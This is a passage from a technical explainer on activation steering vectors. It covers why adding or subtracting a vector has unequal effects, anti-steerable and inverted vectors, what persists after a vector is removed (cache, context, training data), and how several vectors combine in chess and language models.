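The fall and the rise in an action's probability are equal only when that probability starts at 0.5. Otherwise, the difference between them grows with strength. From 0.95, a strength of +3 raises the probability by less than 0.05, while −3 lowers it by 0.46.

Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities removes this kind of asymmetry, but the layers after the vector is added can cause another. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative input. If such a unit's input is −0.5 and the vector adds 1 to it, the output rises from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting the vector lowers the input to −1.5, and the output stays at 0.

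A developer who tests both signs can separate the part of an effect that reverses from the part that does not. Half the difference between the changes at +α and −α is the reversible part, and half their sum is the part that appears with either sign. In the tests of contrastive addition on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the corrigibility score changed by +0.26 at strength +1 and by −0.12 at −1, so the reversible part was 0.19 and the other part 0.07. For sycophancy, the changes were −0.03 and −0.07, so the reversible part was 0.02 and the other part −0.05.

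In *VERS* (2026), reversing a vector called N works at a low strength but breaks the model at a higher one. Added normally, N shortens the reasoning of Qwen 3 models by making them double-check themselves less. To build N, the researchers used one network that describes an activation in words and another that turns the words back into an activation. They took descriptions of moments just before the model expressed doubt, edited them to predict that the model would carry on instead, and averaged the resulting shifts in the reconstructed activations.

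On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, using the same 400 development questions, N at strength 0.25 shortened answers by 24% and −N lengthened them by 35%. These changes are nearly equal as ratios, since N divided the length by 1.32 and −N multiplied it by 1.35. At strength 1, N divided the length by about 2 with no clear loss of accuracy, while −N multiplied it by 3.3. With −N, 55% of answers reached the token limit, compared with less than 1% normally, and accuracy fell by 5 percentage points.

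The researchers also built a separate vector for doubt by editing the same descriptions to predict that the model would double-check. It lengthened answers by 3% to 15% but did not clearly change the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, whereas reversing N increased doubt. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, so opposite instructions need not produce opposite vectors. The researchers suggest that the model may already have been about to express doubt at the places they edited, which would have left little for the edits to add to the activation.

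### A maze policy that responds to one sign

Mini and colleagues found unequal effects in reinforcement learning as early as 2023. They studied a maze-solving network trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes ignored it and went towards the corner.

The researchers made a "cheese vector" by recording the network's activation at the agent's starting position with the cheese in the maze, and subtracting the activation for the same maze without the cheese. They measured the network's choices in 100 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Subtracting the vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a second vector by altering the maze so that its top-right end was higher up. Adding this vector drew the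 network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Changing the strength of either vector from 1 made no appreciable difference to its effect.

The cheese vector's asymmetry may be partly due to how it is constructed. Let h₁ be the activation with cheese and h₀ the activation without it, so that v = h₁ − h₀. At the starting position, subtracting v from h₁ gives exactly h₀, which the network produces naturally in a maze without cheese. At other positions the match is only approximate, but Mini and colleagues report that subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding v gives 2h₁ − h₀, which may not correspond to any maze. It cannot put a second cheese in the maze, and the network had already detected the first. This explanation does not apply to the corner vector, whose one-sided effect the researchers described as surprising.

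Similar asymmetries occur in language models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models were often easier to steer in one direction along a dimension than in the opposite direction.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector can also have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on particular inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues called such inputs "anti-steerable" and found that they made up almost half of many of the affected datasets. They suspected that the vectors had captured incidental features as well as the behaviour, even though the researchers had randomised which answer choice was positive.

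*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how often steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect, using seven formats for the training prompts. Each test used 500 examples and recorded how the vector changed the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. Depending on the format, the gap moved the wrong way in 29% to 43% of all examples. In the six least steerable datasets, it moved the wrong way in about half, and the average effect was also negative with some formats.

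Reversing the vector would not help when it moves some inputs in the intended direction and others in the opposite direction. Suppose that 60 of 100 inputs move by +1 and the other 40 by −0.5. The average is +0.4, so the vector appears to work. With the opposite sign, the 40 inputs would probably move as intended, but the 60 would move the wrong way. The average also can't be used to tell which group a new input belongs to.

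Some inputs hardly respond, which is a different failure. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the scores, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. The paper also calls these prompts anti-steerable, so figures for anti-steerable inputs in different studies do not always describe the same thing.

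The problem does not always appear. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means vector, which made a 1.5-billion-parameter model rely more on the text supplied with a question, helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. If the count covers only answers that changed between wrong and right, it would miss small shifts in the wrong direction, which the tests based on score gaps include.

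### Vectors that detect a behaviour and suppress it

A natural way to avoid unreliable vectors is to choose ones that clearly separate positive from negative examples. Braun found in his thesis that steering was more reliable when the activations from the two groups of examples were further apart along the vector. He tested this on 36 behaviour datasets with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector to the residual stream.

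In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found that some vectors in individual attention heads separate the examples very well and point towards the positive ones, yet consistently make the behaviour less common when added. They call these inverted steering vectors. The effect is reversed across a whole set of inputs, not just for particular anti-steerable inputs, so changing a vector's sign makes it useful.

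Adding v can reduce the behaviour it was meant to increase, even if v separates the positive and negative examples well. Under the approximation used to choose a direction, a small push αv changes the behaviour by about α qᵀv, where q is the direction in which the behaviour increases fastest. The examples determine v but not q, so qᵀv can be negative. If v = (2, 1) and q = (−1, 1), then qᵀv = −1, and adding v reduces the behaviour.

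#### How the researchers found them

Torop and colleagues worked with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They studied five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. For each concept, they computed a difference-of-means vector at every attention head. They kept the heads where a random positive example had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher along the vector than a random negative one, or 80% for truthfulness, compared with 50% for guessing.

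They then steered each of these heads separately at more than 40 strengths (α) between −200 and 200, using multiple-choice questions. They discarded strengths that produced more invalid answers or made the model choose the same option more than 80% of the time. For each model and concept, they selected the three vectors with the largest inverted effect from those whose effect fell fairly steadily as α rose, and measured them again on new questions.

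The 45 inverted vectors came from 15 combinations of model and concept. In Qwen, a wealth-seeking vector ranked positive examples above negative ones 97% of the time, but each increase in its strength lowered the wealth-seeking score. The highest score at negative strengths was 0.5 above the lowest at positive strengths.

The study shows that inverted vectors exist for every model and concept tested, but not what share of well-separating heads they make up. The researchers chose exactly three per combination, so the total of 45 reflects their procedure rather than how common such vectors are.

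#### The proposed explanation

Adding a vector to a head makes that head's output more like its output when the concept is present. Torop and colleagues examined how this affected later heads that also detected the concept. Ordinary vectors moved the later heads' outputs towards their values when the concept is present, while inverted vectors moved them towards their values when it is absent. They measured this at the last token of the question, so the difference arose before the model had written anything.

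They turned this into a score by measuring how fast each later head's reading changed with α, relative to its normal variation, and averaging over the heads. A negative score predicts an inverted vector. The score's sign gave the right prediction for 81% of the 90 vectors in the comparison, half of which were inverted. Among the 36 clearest cases, the score separated inverted vectors from the others almost perfectly.

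Torop and colleagues present the pattern as a sign of inversion rather than its cause, so it remains unclear why the later heads respond in the opposite way. Some heads may detect a concept as part of a circuit that counteracts it, which would explain both the good detection and the inverted effect, but this is speculation.

The score is still useful for choosing the sign of the steering. Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method, steers the heads that best detect a concept, using the same sign for all of them. Torop and colleagues reversed the sign at heads with a negative score and improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. In the truthfulness experiments on Gemma, another model judged 71% of answers truthful without steering. When meant to raise that share, the original method left it unchanged and the corrected version raised it to 82%. When meant to lower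 it, the original method raised it to 75% and the corrected version lowered it to 65%.

Computing the score requires only forward passes. For Gemma on the corrigibility questions, this takes about three seconds per combination of head and strength, while generating answers takes nearly three minutes, not counting the time to judge them.

### Why the vector may not reveal its sign

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some of this unpredictability is unavoidable. They still assume that each concept has a direction, but not that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. An activation with d numbers can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

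In the hypothesis, the ideal move for a single prompt is the difference between its original activation and one that leads to a fluent answer expressing the target concept. This difference forms the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many prompts usually points somewhat to the side of the axis. The sideways part helps if it contains more of the target concept than of all other concepts combined. Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the target concept.

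Because of this overlap, a developer can't tell from the vectors alone which case applies. For example, an activation with two numbers might represent three concepts, with formality in the direction (1, 0), politeness in (0, 1) and legal language in (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) may then consist of one unit of legal language, or of one unit each of formality and politeness. For a developer who wants legal language, the vector is entirely on target in the first case and entirely off target in the second. Gao and colleagues prove that when there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can always produce the same difference. In that situation, no rule based only on the difference vector and the steering vector can reliably predict the effect.

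If the difference vector determined the response, prompts with similar difference vectors should need similar strengths for a concept to appear in the answer. The researchers tested this on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma by recording the strength at which each concept first appeared for each prompt. The correlation was −0.03 and not statistically significant.

This result fits the hypothesis, but noise in the judgements or the coarse steps in strength could also have weakened a real relationship. The test also measured when a concept appeared, so it gives only indirect evidence about effects in the wrong direction. The proof covers only predictions from the two vectors. A developer can still run the model with the vector on, as Torop and colleagues did to find inverted heads and as SteerBoost does with the first six tokens of an answer. In practice, this means testing positive and negative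 strengths as two separate controls.

### A steering vector as a changed bias

Removing a vector avoids these questions about sign. Steering with a constant vector can be mathematically identical to editing weights, even though the vector is easy to remove.

Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. With steering, it computes

W(h + αv) + b = Wh + (b + αWv)

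The right-hand side is the same layer without steering and with its bias changed from b to b + αWv. For example, let W = (2, −1), h = (3, 1), v = (1, 1), b = 0.5 and α = 2. The steered activation is (5, 3), and the layer's output is 10 − 3 + 0.5 = 7.5. Since Wv = 1, the equivalent bias is 2.5, and the unsteered activation gives the same output, 6 − 1 + 2.5 = 7.5.

In a transformer, adding αv to the residual stream is exactly equivalent to adding it to the output bias of the layer that writes to the stream just before the intervention. Mini and colleagues likewise describe their maze intervention as a custom bias at the point where the network adds a block's result. Adding αv to the next layer's bias instead is usually not equivalent, because the residual stream is normalised before it enters that layer and also bypasses it to reach later ones. The equivalence holds only if α and v are the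 same at every token, so a gate, a per-token strength, or a vector added only to the end of a prompt cannot become a fixed bias.

A steering vector is removable because the developer stores and applies it separately, not because of what it computes. If the developer writes αv into the model file and deletes the original, the change is permanent. Fine-tuning only the biases is as fully reversible as adding a steering vector if the developer keeps the original bias values.

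Subtracting αv from an altered bias may not recover the original exactly, because of rounding. The bfloat16 format, often used to store language models, can represent 100 and 100.5 but nothing in between. Adding 100 to a bias of 0.01 gives 100 after rounding, so subtracting 100 leaves 0 instead of 0.01. Saving a copy of the original bias and restoring it avoids this error.

The effect also depends on the vector remaining present during a single forward pass. Shih and colleagues added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any changes made by the layers in between. They did this with seven effective vectors in each of two models. In all fourteen cases, the effect on the task disappeared unless they waited until late in the network to subtract the vector, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The changes made by earlier layers were not enough to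 sustain the effect without the vector.

### What remains when the strength returns to zero

Setting α to zero affects only the computation that follows. The steered policy may already have left traces in several places.

| What remains | How it can carry the effect forward | How to clear it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached keys and values | Later tokens draw on them through attention | Discard the cache and recompute it without the vector | Experiments |
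| Text in the context | The policy continues from its own steered words | Delete or regenerate the text | Reasoning |
| Recurrent state | Each new state depends on the previous one | Reset the state | Reasoning |
| Changes in the environment | The policy meets situations it would not have reached | Restore the environment, if possible | Reasoning |
| Saved memory | Notes or summaries return in later sessions | Delete entries made under steering | Reasoning |
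| Outputs used for training | The new weights reproduce the behaviour | Restore the earlier weights or retrain without the outputs | Experiments |

Applying −α afterwards does not cancel these traces. Opposite vectors cancel when they are added to the same activation, but applying a negative strength at later tokens leaves the earlier activations unchanged and adds a new disturbance.

#### Cached keys and values

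When a transformer reads a token, every attention layer computes two vectors from it, a key and a value, and the system stores both in a cache. For each later token, attention uses the keys to weight the earlier tokens, then combines their values according to those weights. Adding a steering vector changes the keys and values in the layers above it, and the changed keys and values stay in the cache after the developer switches the steering vector off.

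*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) shows that changing only the cache can steer a model. After the model has processed the prompt, the method adds stored vectors to the cached keys and values of a chosen token. The model then generates text without further intervention, and every later token can attend to the altered entries.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the same kind of persistence after ordinary steering. They gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder a conversation whose first question and answer were already written. While the model built the cache for this text, they added a vector for a concept, such as death or programming, to the middle third of its layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The visible text was the same with and without steering, so any difference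 in the reply had to come through the cache.

When the prompt contained only a short explanation of the procedure, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. When it also contained a document about how cached information reaches later tokens, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. With the most favourable prompts, the researchers could often identify from an intermediate layer which of nine concepts they had injected, although they never identified cats or bread.

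The traces also affected answers to some unrelated questions. Answers to simple factual questions hardly changed, but for questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" moved by up to 25.8 percentage points. An ordinary conversation might therefore seem normal after removal even if the answers to such questions have changed.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that such effects may persist without the model recognising them, so asking the model whether a vector still affects it is a poor test of removal.

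Much less persists when the developer steers only a few tokens. *VERS* took 789 answers that the model had written with N added at paragraph breaks and ran them through the model again, with and without the vector. About 1% of the 1.93 million tokens came directly after a steered break, and their probabilities changed enormously. Steering could affect the rest only through the cache. For 99.1% of these remaining tokens, the probability with steering was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the probability without it, and it was more than 10 times as high for only 30 of them.

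The two experiments used different models, vectors and strengths, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered every token of the first exchange at 22 layers, which left far more altered entries in the cache than the other experiment did. *VERS* also cites work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns, because the effects built up in the cache.

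#### Text, state and memory

Recomputing the cache does not change the text already generated under steering. Suppose a model flatters a user under steering and the developer then switches the vector off. The flattering answer is still in the context, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text so far, so the next answer may flatter too. Ye and colleagues found that text showing a behaviour often primes the model for more of it, which supports this expectation. The comparison in *VERS* controlled for this effect by using the same steered text in both runs.

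A policy with a recurrent state can carry the effect of an added vector past its removal, even without any text. If each new state keeps 90% of the previous one, about 35% of the disturbance remains ten steps after removal and 0.5% after fifty. A real network is nonlinear, so the disturbance could also last much longer or push the state into a different pattern. The gridworld network has no recurrent state, but the vector can still leave the agent on a different square.

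Changes outside the policy may be impossible to reverse. A chess program cannot take back a move, and a software agent may have sent an email or deleted a file. An agent that saves notes for later sessions can also bring text written under steering into a conversation that begins long after the vector was removed.

#### Outputs used for training

A control leaves its most durable trace when its effects are trained into a new set of weights. In *VERS*, the researchers steered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 while it solved 6,268 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a copy of the model on the shortest correct solution to each. Without any steering, the copy used 33.2% fewer tokens than the original on 1,000 new problems of mixed difficulty, and 28.7% fewer on 400 hard ones. Its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower on the first set and 1.4 points lower on the second.

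The researchers fine-tuned a second copy on the shortest correct unsteered solutions, and it saved only 0.2% and 2.1%. The shorter style therefore came from the steered text rather than from selecting short solutions. The training method also mattered. When they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected solutions instead, steered data saved 9.7% on the mixed problems and unsteered data saved 8.5%.

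They transferred the style deliberately and trained each copy only once. A company that collects conversations for training could transfer a steered behaviour to a new model by accident, although steered text would probably make up a much smaller share of its data. Setting α to zero in the new model would have no effect, because the behaviour no longer depends on the vector.

### An off, on, off test

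A developer can check that the control switches off by running the policy without the vector, then with it, then without it again. The procedure below is a proposal based on the mechanisms already described, not an established protocol. It uses a two-turn conversation, in which the policy generates an answer and then receives a second question.

| Run | Strength | First answer in the context | Cache | Purpose |
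|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Unsteered | New | Reference |
| 2 | 0 | Unsteered | New | Measures random variation |
| 3 | α | Steered | New | Confirms that the vector works |
| 4 | 0 | Unsteered | New | Tests complete removal |
| 5 | 0 | Steered | Recomputed without the vector | Measures the effect of the text |
| 6 | 0 | Steered | Kept from run 3 | Adds the effect of the cache |

All the runs use the same prompts and random seeds. If the probabilities are also the same, the policy should choose the same tokens, so run 4 should reproduce run 1. Small differences can arise because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, especially when the number of simultaneous requests changes. Run 2 shows the size of these differences. A larger gap between runs 1 and 4 means that some state has carried over or the vector is still active. In runs 5 and 6, the developer switches the vector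 off after the first answer.

Comparing only the generated text would exaggerate some effects and miss others, because one different token early in an answer changes everything after it, while a substantial shift in probabilities may not change the chosen token. A better method is to feed the policy the same fixed answer to the second question in every run and calculate the KL divergence from run 1 at each token. The difference between runs 5 and 6 then isolates the cache's effect, as in the two experiments on cached steering.

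For an agent, run 4 must also start from a saved copy of the environment, with the recurrent state reset and any new memories deleted. If run 4 doesn't match the reference, the developer can restore one component at a time to find the cause. Another run with a very small α, such as 5% of the working strength, would show whether the test can detect a vector left on by mistake.

The developer should record run 1 before any steered outputs enter the training data. A reference made with a later version of the model may already contain the behaviour, and run 4 would then match it perfectly.

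## Applying several controls at once

Most results so far come from adding a single vector. A developer may need several in a deployed model, such as one for the language of its answers and another for their length, and would like to add or remove each without rebuilding the others. How well this works depends partly on where in the network the vectors are added.

### When effects add

Controls that act on the output scores combine exactly. Let sᵢ(a) be the amount that control i adds to the score of action a at strength 1. With several controls on, the policy becomes

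π′(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × exp(α₁s₁(a) + α₂s₂(a) + …)

Controls can be added in any order, and removing one doesn't change what the others add. Their effects on the probabilities don't add in the same way, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose a policy chooses among three moves with equal probability, and one control adds 1 to the score of the first move while another adds 1 to the score of the second. Alone, each control raises its move's probability from 0.33 to 0.58. With both on, the first two moves each reach only 0.42, because raising the score of one lowers the probability of the other.

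Vectors added to an activation combine this neatly only when they are small. Let z(h) be the scores that the remaining layers compute from h, and let δ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ be the combined move. Then

z(h + δ) ≈ z(h) + Jδ = z(h) + α₁Jv₁ + α₂Jv₂

where J holds the rate at which each score changes with each number in h. At the last hidden layer the formula is exact. At earlier layers, the next term in the expansion contains the product α₁α₂, an effect that neither vector has by itself.

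For example, suppose a unit outputs zero for any negative input, and its input is −1.5. Either vector alone raises the input by 1, to −0.5, so the output stays at 0. Both together raise the input to 0.5, and the unit switches on. A developer who tested each vector separately would see no effect on this unit. Doubling both strengths doubles the first-order effects but quadruples the product term, so vectors whose effects roughly add at low strengths may not do so at high ones.

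### The joint cost

The KL formula for one vector extends to several if their sum takes the place of αv:

D(π ‖ π′) ≈ ½ (Σαᵢvᵢ)ᵀ F (Σαᵢvᵢ)

For two vectors, multiplying this out gives

½α₁² v₁ᵀFv₁ + ½α₂² v₂ᵀFv₂ + α₁α₂ v₁ᵀFv₂

The first two terms measure how much each vector changes the policy on its own. The cross term depends on whether the vectors change it in the same way. If gᵢ(a) is the rate at which vector i changes the log-probability of action a, then v₁ᵀFv₂ is the average of g₁(a)g₂(a). With positive strengths, the cross term is positive when both vectors make the same actions more likely, so the total change is larger than the sum of the first two terms. The cross term is zero when the vectors' effects are unrelated. It is negative when they partly cancel, which makes the total change smaller than that sum.

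Dividing v₁ᵀFv₂ by √(v₁ᵀFv₁ × v₂ᵀFv₂) gives an overlap c between −1 and 1, which works like a correlation. If n vectors each cost ε alone and their average overlap is c, the stack costs

ε × [n + n(n − 1)c]

Three vectors that each change the policy by 0.1 nats would change it by 0.3 nats together if their effects were unrelated. If the vectors were identical, the combined change would be 0.9 nats, because tripling the strength of one vector multiplies its effect in nats by nine. To keep the combined change D within a limit ε, the developer can multiply every strength by √(ε / D).

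This overlap differs from the cosine similarity between the vectors. For example, if an action's score is the sum of two numbers in h, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) raise that score equally and have an overlap of 1, even though they are perpendicular. This may be one reason why similarity between directions is such a poor predictor of how controls affect each other.

### Three chess tactics

Poupart and colleagues tested stacking on Maia-1500, a frozen chess network trained to predict the moves of human players rated about 1500. They built one vector for each of three tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, and in a skewer the more valuable piece stands in front.

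For each of three tactics, the researchers fitted a vector to 40 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, with a reward of 1 for the listed solution and 0 for any other legal move. The vectors acted at all six residual blocks of the network. The researchers scaled each vector to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, then applied all three together without rescaling them.

The gain is the average rise in the log-probability of the correct move on new puzzles. "Gain alone" is the gain from adding only the vector for the puzzle's own tactic.

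| Method | Gain alone | Gain with all three | Minimum retention | Joint KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 0.378 | 0.761 | 1.49 | 0.661 |
| LoRA | 0.378 | 0.803 | 1.56 | 0.658 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.382 | 0.807 | 1.58 | 0.670 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.403 | 0.804 | 1.53 | 0.689 |

A gain of 0.403 multiplies the correct move's probability by about 1.5 on a typical puzzle, and a gain of 0.804 multiplies it by about 2.2. Retention is the gain on a tactic with other vectors also on, divided by the gain with its own vector alone. The table gives the lowest retention across all the pairs and the full set of three. This was 1.53, so adding other vectors increased the gain on every tactic by at least about half. Versions of Maia trained on weaker and stronger players gave similar results, with the average gain rising from 0.425 to 0.897 for Maia-1100 and from 0.418 to 0.928 for Maia-1900.

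The joint KL of 0.689 is between the 0.3 expected for unrelated vectors and the 0.9 expected for identical ones. Solving 0.1 × (3 + 6c) = 0.689 gives an average overlap c of about 0.65, if the quadratic approximation still holds for a change this large.

#### Combined skills or a larger push

The pin and skewer vectors thus improve the policy's play on fork puzzles. Skill at one tactic may help with the others. But all three vectors may contain the same general change, such as a preference for forcing moves, in which case stacking them mostly strengthens that change.

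The published figures allow a partial check. For any control, the gain on a correct move equals A − D, where D is the KL divergence and A is the rise in the correct move's score minus the average rise over all moves (weighted by their original probabilities). The table adds D back to the gain to get A for four placements of the vectors, assuming that a single vector's divergence equals its target of 0.1.

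| Where the vectors act | Gain alone | Gain with all three | Joint KL | A, one vector | A, three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.417 | 0.765 | 0.719 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| All six blocks | 0.403 | 0.804 | 0.689 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| Last block | 0.152 | 0.104 | 0.638 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Policy head | 0.093 | −0.082 | 0.640 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

In every row, A is almost three times as large with three vectors as with one. If the score changes add, the vectors for the other two tactics must each help a puzzle about as much as the vector for its own tactic does. A larger push along a shared direction would explain this better than three separate skills would.

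The vectors still differ from one another. Doubling the data to 80 puzzles per tactic raised the joint KL only from 0.690 to 0.702, so the differences are not just noise from small samples. But they seem to contribute little to solving the tactic that each vector was built for.

A direct test would apply one vector at a KL of 0.689 and compare its gain with the stack's. Poupart and colleagues did not run this test or report how each vector affects the other tactics' puzzles. A single vector would need about 2.6 times its original strength to reach that KL. If the scores kept changing in proportion, A would be about 1.32 and the gain about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the stack. On this rough estimate, stacking works better, but one enlarged vector would provide more than three quarters of the stack's gain. Another useful comparison would be a vector fitted to all 120 puzzles at once.

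#### Failure at the policy head

When the vectors acted only in the policy head, the part of the network that chooses the move, each one helped slightly on its own, but all three together made the correct move less likely. The minimum retention was −1.48, meaning that in the worst case, the loss on a tactic with all three vectors was about one and a half times the gain from its own vector alone.

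The values of A suggest an explanation. Adding the other two vectors roughly tripled the benefit, from 0.19 to 0.56, but multiplied the penalty by more than six, from 0.10 to 0.64. In the residual blocks, each vector's benefit was large enough to outweigh that increase. If this explanation is right, the vectors in the head were too strong together rather than incompatible. By the same approximations, running all three at 44% of their strength would turn the loss of 0.082 into a gain of about 0.12. Learned adaptations of the head avoided a loss but gained little from stacking. LoRA went from 0.182 to 0.196 and fine-tuning from 0.187 to 0.223.

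#### One block or several

Poupart and colleagues also restricted each vector to a single block. They compared placing all three vectors at the same block with giving each its own block, chosen by the size of the gradients. As a control, they swapped the tactics among those blocks.

| Placement | Gain alone | Gain with all three | Minimum retention | Joint KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same block | 0.416 ± 0.007 | 0.764 ± 0.015 | 1.53 | 0.716 |
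| Separate blocks, chosen by gradient | 0.356 ± 0.012 | 0.754 ± 0.022 | 1.60 | 0.644 |
| Separate blocks, swapped | 0.388 ± 0.009 | 0.774 ± 0.020 | 1.47 | 0.615 |

The gains are about the same in all three arrangements, given their spreads. Separating the vectors mainly lowered the joint KL, by 10% in one arrangement and 14% in the other. The swapped arrangement changed the policy least, so the gradients were a poor guide to where each vector should go.

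### Stacking in language models

A language model may have to combine instructions that have little in common, unlike chess tactics, which all reward strong moves. In Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues' *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), the controls were the language of the answer, its brevity, and compliance with harmful requests. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 and 32 billion.

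Each vector was a difference of mean activations at the last token before the answer. The vector for brevity, for example, came from 540 pairs of prompts, one with and one without a request such as "Be concise". Language steering worked best at earlier layers, and the other two worked best mostly in the middle of the network. The researchers therefore added each vector at its own best layer, using the strength that had worked best when it was used alone.

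The score for each combination was the harmonic mean of the separate measures, which is low if any one of them is low. If 90% of answers are in the right language, relevance is 0.9, and the answers are only 10% shorter, the harmonic mean is 0.25, while the ordinary average would be 0.63. By this standard, pairs of vectors generally worked together, and sets of three partly did. The vectors were close to perpendicular, but those for language and brevity became more alike at later layers, where combining them was less reliable.

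The score still allows fairly poor answers. In one example of success, an 8-billion-parameter Llama was asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. The reply is in German and only ten words long, but it contains basic grammatical errors and does not mention herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues suggest that earlier results were mixed partly because of where researchers added the vectors. In work from 2024, several safety-related vectors summed at one place interfered with one another, while a small 2025 experiment that added vectors at separate layers succeeded with two formatting instructions.

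*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) applied up to four style vectors at once to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Using separate layers was not enough to make the vectors work together, even though the styles in each set were designed to be compatible. The set for news summaries was a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book.

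Researchers compared four ways of combining the vectors: making them perpendicular before summing, adding them at different layers, averaging them at their tuned strengths, and averaging them at equal length. With every method, the styles became much weaker as the number of vectors grew. Increasing the strength restored some of the style but made the output less coherent, and the best balance had to be found separately for each setting.

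The way Subbiah and colleagues tuned the vectors may have made this conflict hard to avoid. They had made each vector as strong as possible while keeping the average coherence score at 75 out of 100 or higher. Adding two such vectors at full strength could easily lower coherence below that level. Averaging four vectors avoids the larger combined change but leaves each with a quarter of its strength.

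The effect of adding two vectors also depends on the angle between them. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45 at one layer, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone had 0.46. If all the vectors have length 1, adding the first pair gives a push of 0.55 along each intended direction and adding the second gives 1.46, so the same strengths undershoot for the first pair and overshoot for the second. The lengths of the original vectors also varied between layers, so an unscaled sum could favour one trait early in the network and another later.

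### Two vectors that make a third behaviour

Adding two vectors can produce an effect unrelated to what either does alone, not just one that is too weak or too strong. In the second experiment of *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt trained two vectors to steer a language model towards two different tasks. He also trained them so that their sum would steer it towards a third task unrelated to either.

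Olah claims that networks combine features by adding them, so the vector for informal writing plus the vector for feedback should represent informal feedback. A sum that produces something else is a counterexample. This can happen if some units switch on only when both vectors are present and later layers connect those units to a third task. The two vectors together then make the model perform that task, although neither does so alone.

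Hewitt optimised these vectors for this effect, as he did the one that performed four tasks, but the result still means that testing each control alone cannot show that a stack is safe. Ten controls can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, even without varying their strengths. Testing them all is rarely practical, so it makes sense to allow only the combinations that have been tested.

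### Growing activations and vectors that interfere

In Deng's *GEMS* (2026), ordinary stacking destroyed the output of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Adding three vectors (labelled empathy, accountability and minimalism) together at 12 consecutive layers, at a strength of 0.3, raised the model's perplexity from 15 to about 80,000.

Deng attributes the collapse to two causes. One is that additions at successive layers accumulate. At a strength of 0.5, the activations grew to as much as 3.4 times their normal length, and the model became much less certain about its next word. On a test prompt, the probability of the most likely token fell from 43% to 11%.

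The other proposed cause is interference between the directions. The cosine similarity between the final activation and an added vector fell from 0.64–0.66 with one vector on to 0.38–0.43 with all three on. The vectors were very alike, with pairwise similarities of 0.74–0.87, and Deng argues that their shared part grew at the expense of what distinguished each one.

Simple geometry does not support this explanation. Three vectors of equal length with pairwise similarities of 0.8 have a sum whose similarity to each of them is 0.93, so adding them should have kept the activation well aligned with all three. Nonlinear processing in later layers may account for more of the loss, since the activations had grown so much by then. The high similarity probably comes from how the vectors were built. Each is the difference between a statement expressing an attitude and a neutral request shared by all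 three, so they all include whatever separates a statement from a request.

### Perpendicular directions and fixed lengths

GEMS, the method that Deng proposes, deals with both problems without any training. At every steered layer and token, it removes from each vector the part that lies along the attention output or along the vectors before it. It then mixes the attention output and the vectors in proportions that keep the original length:

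new output = ‖ΔH‖ (w₀u + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃), with w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

Here ΔH is the attention output, u is its direction, and the eᵢ are the perpendicular versions of the vectors. The method applies this most strongly in the middle layers and fades it out toward the earlier and later layers.

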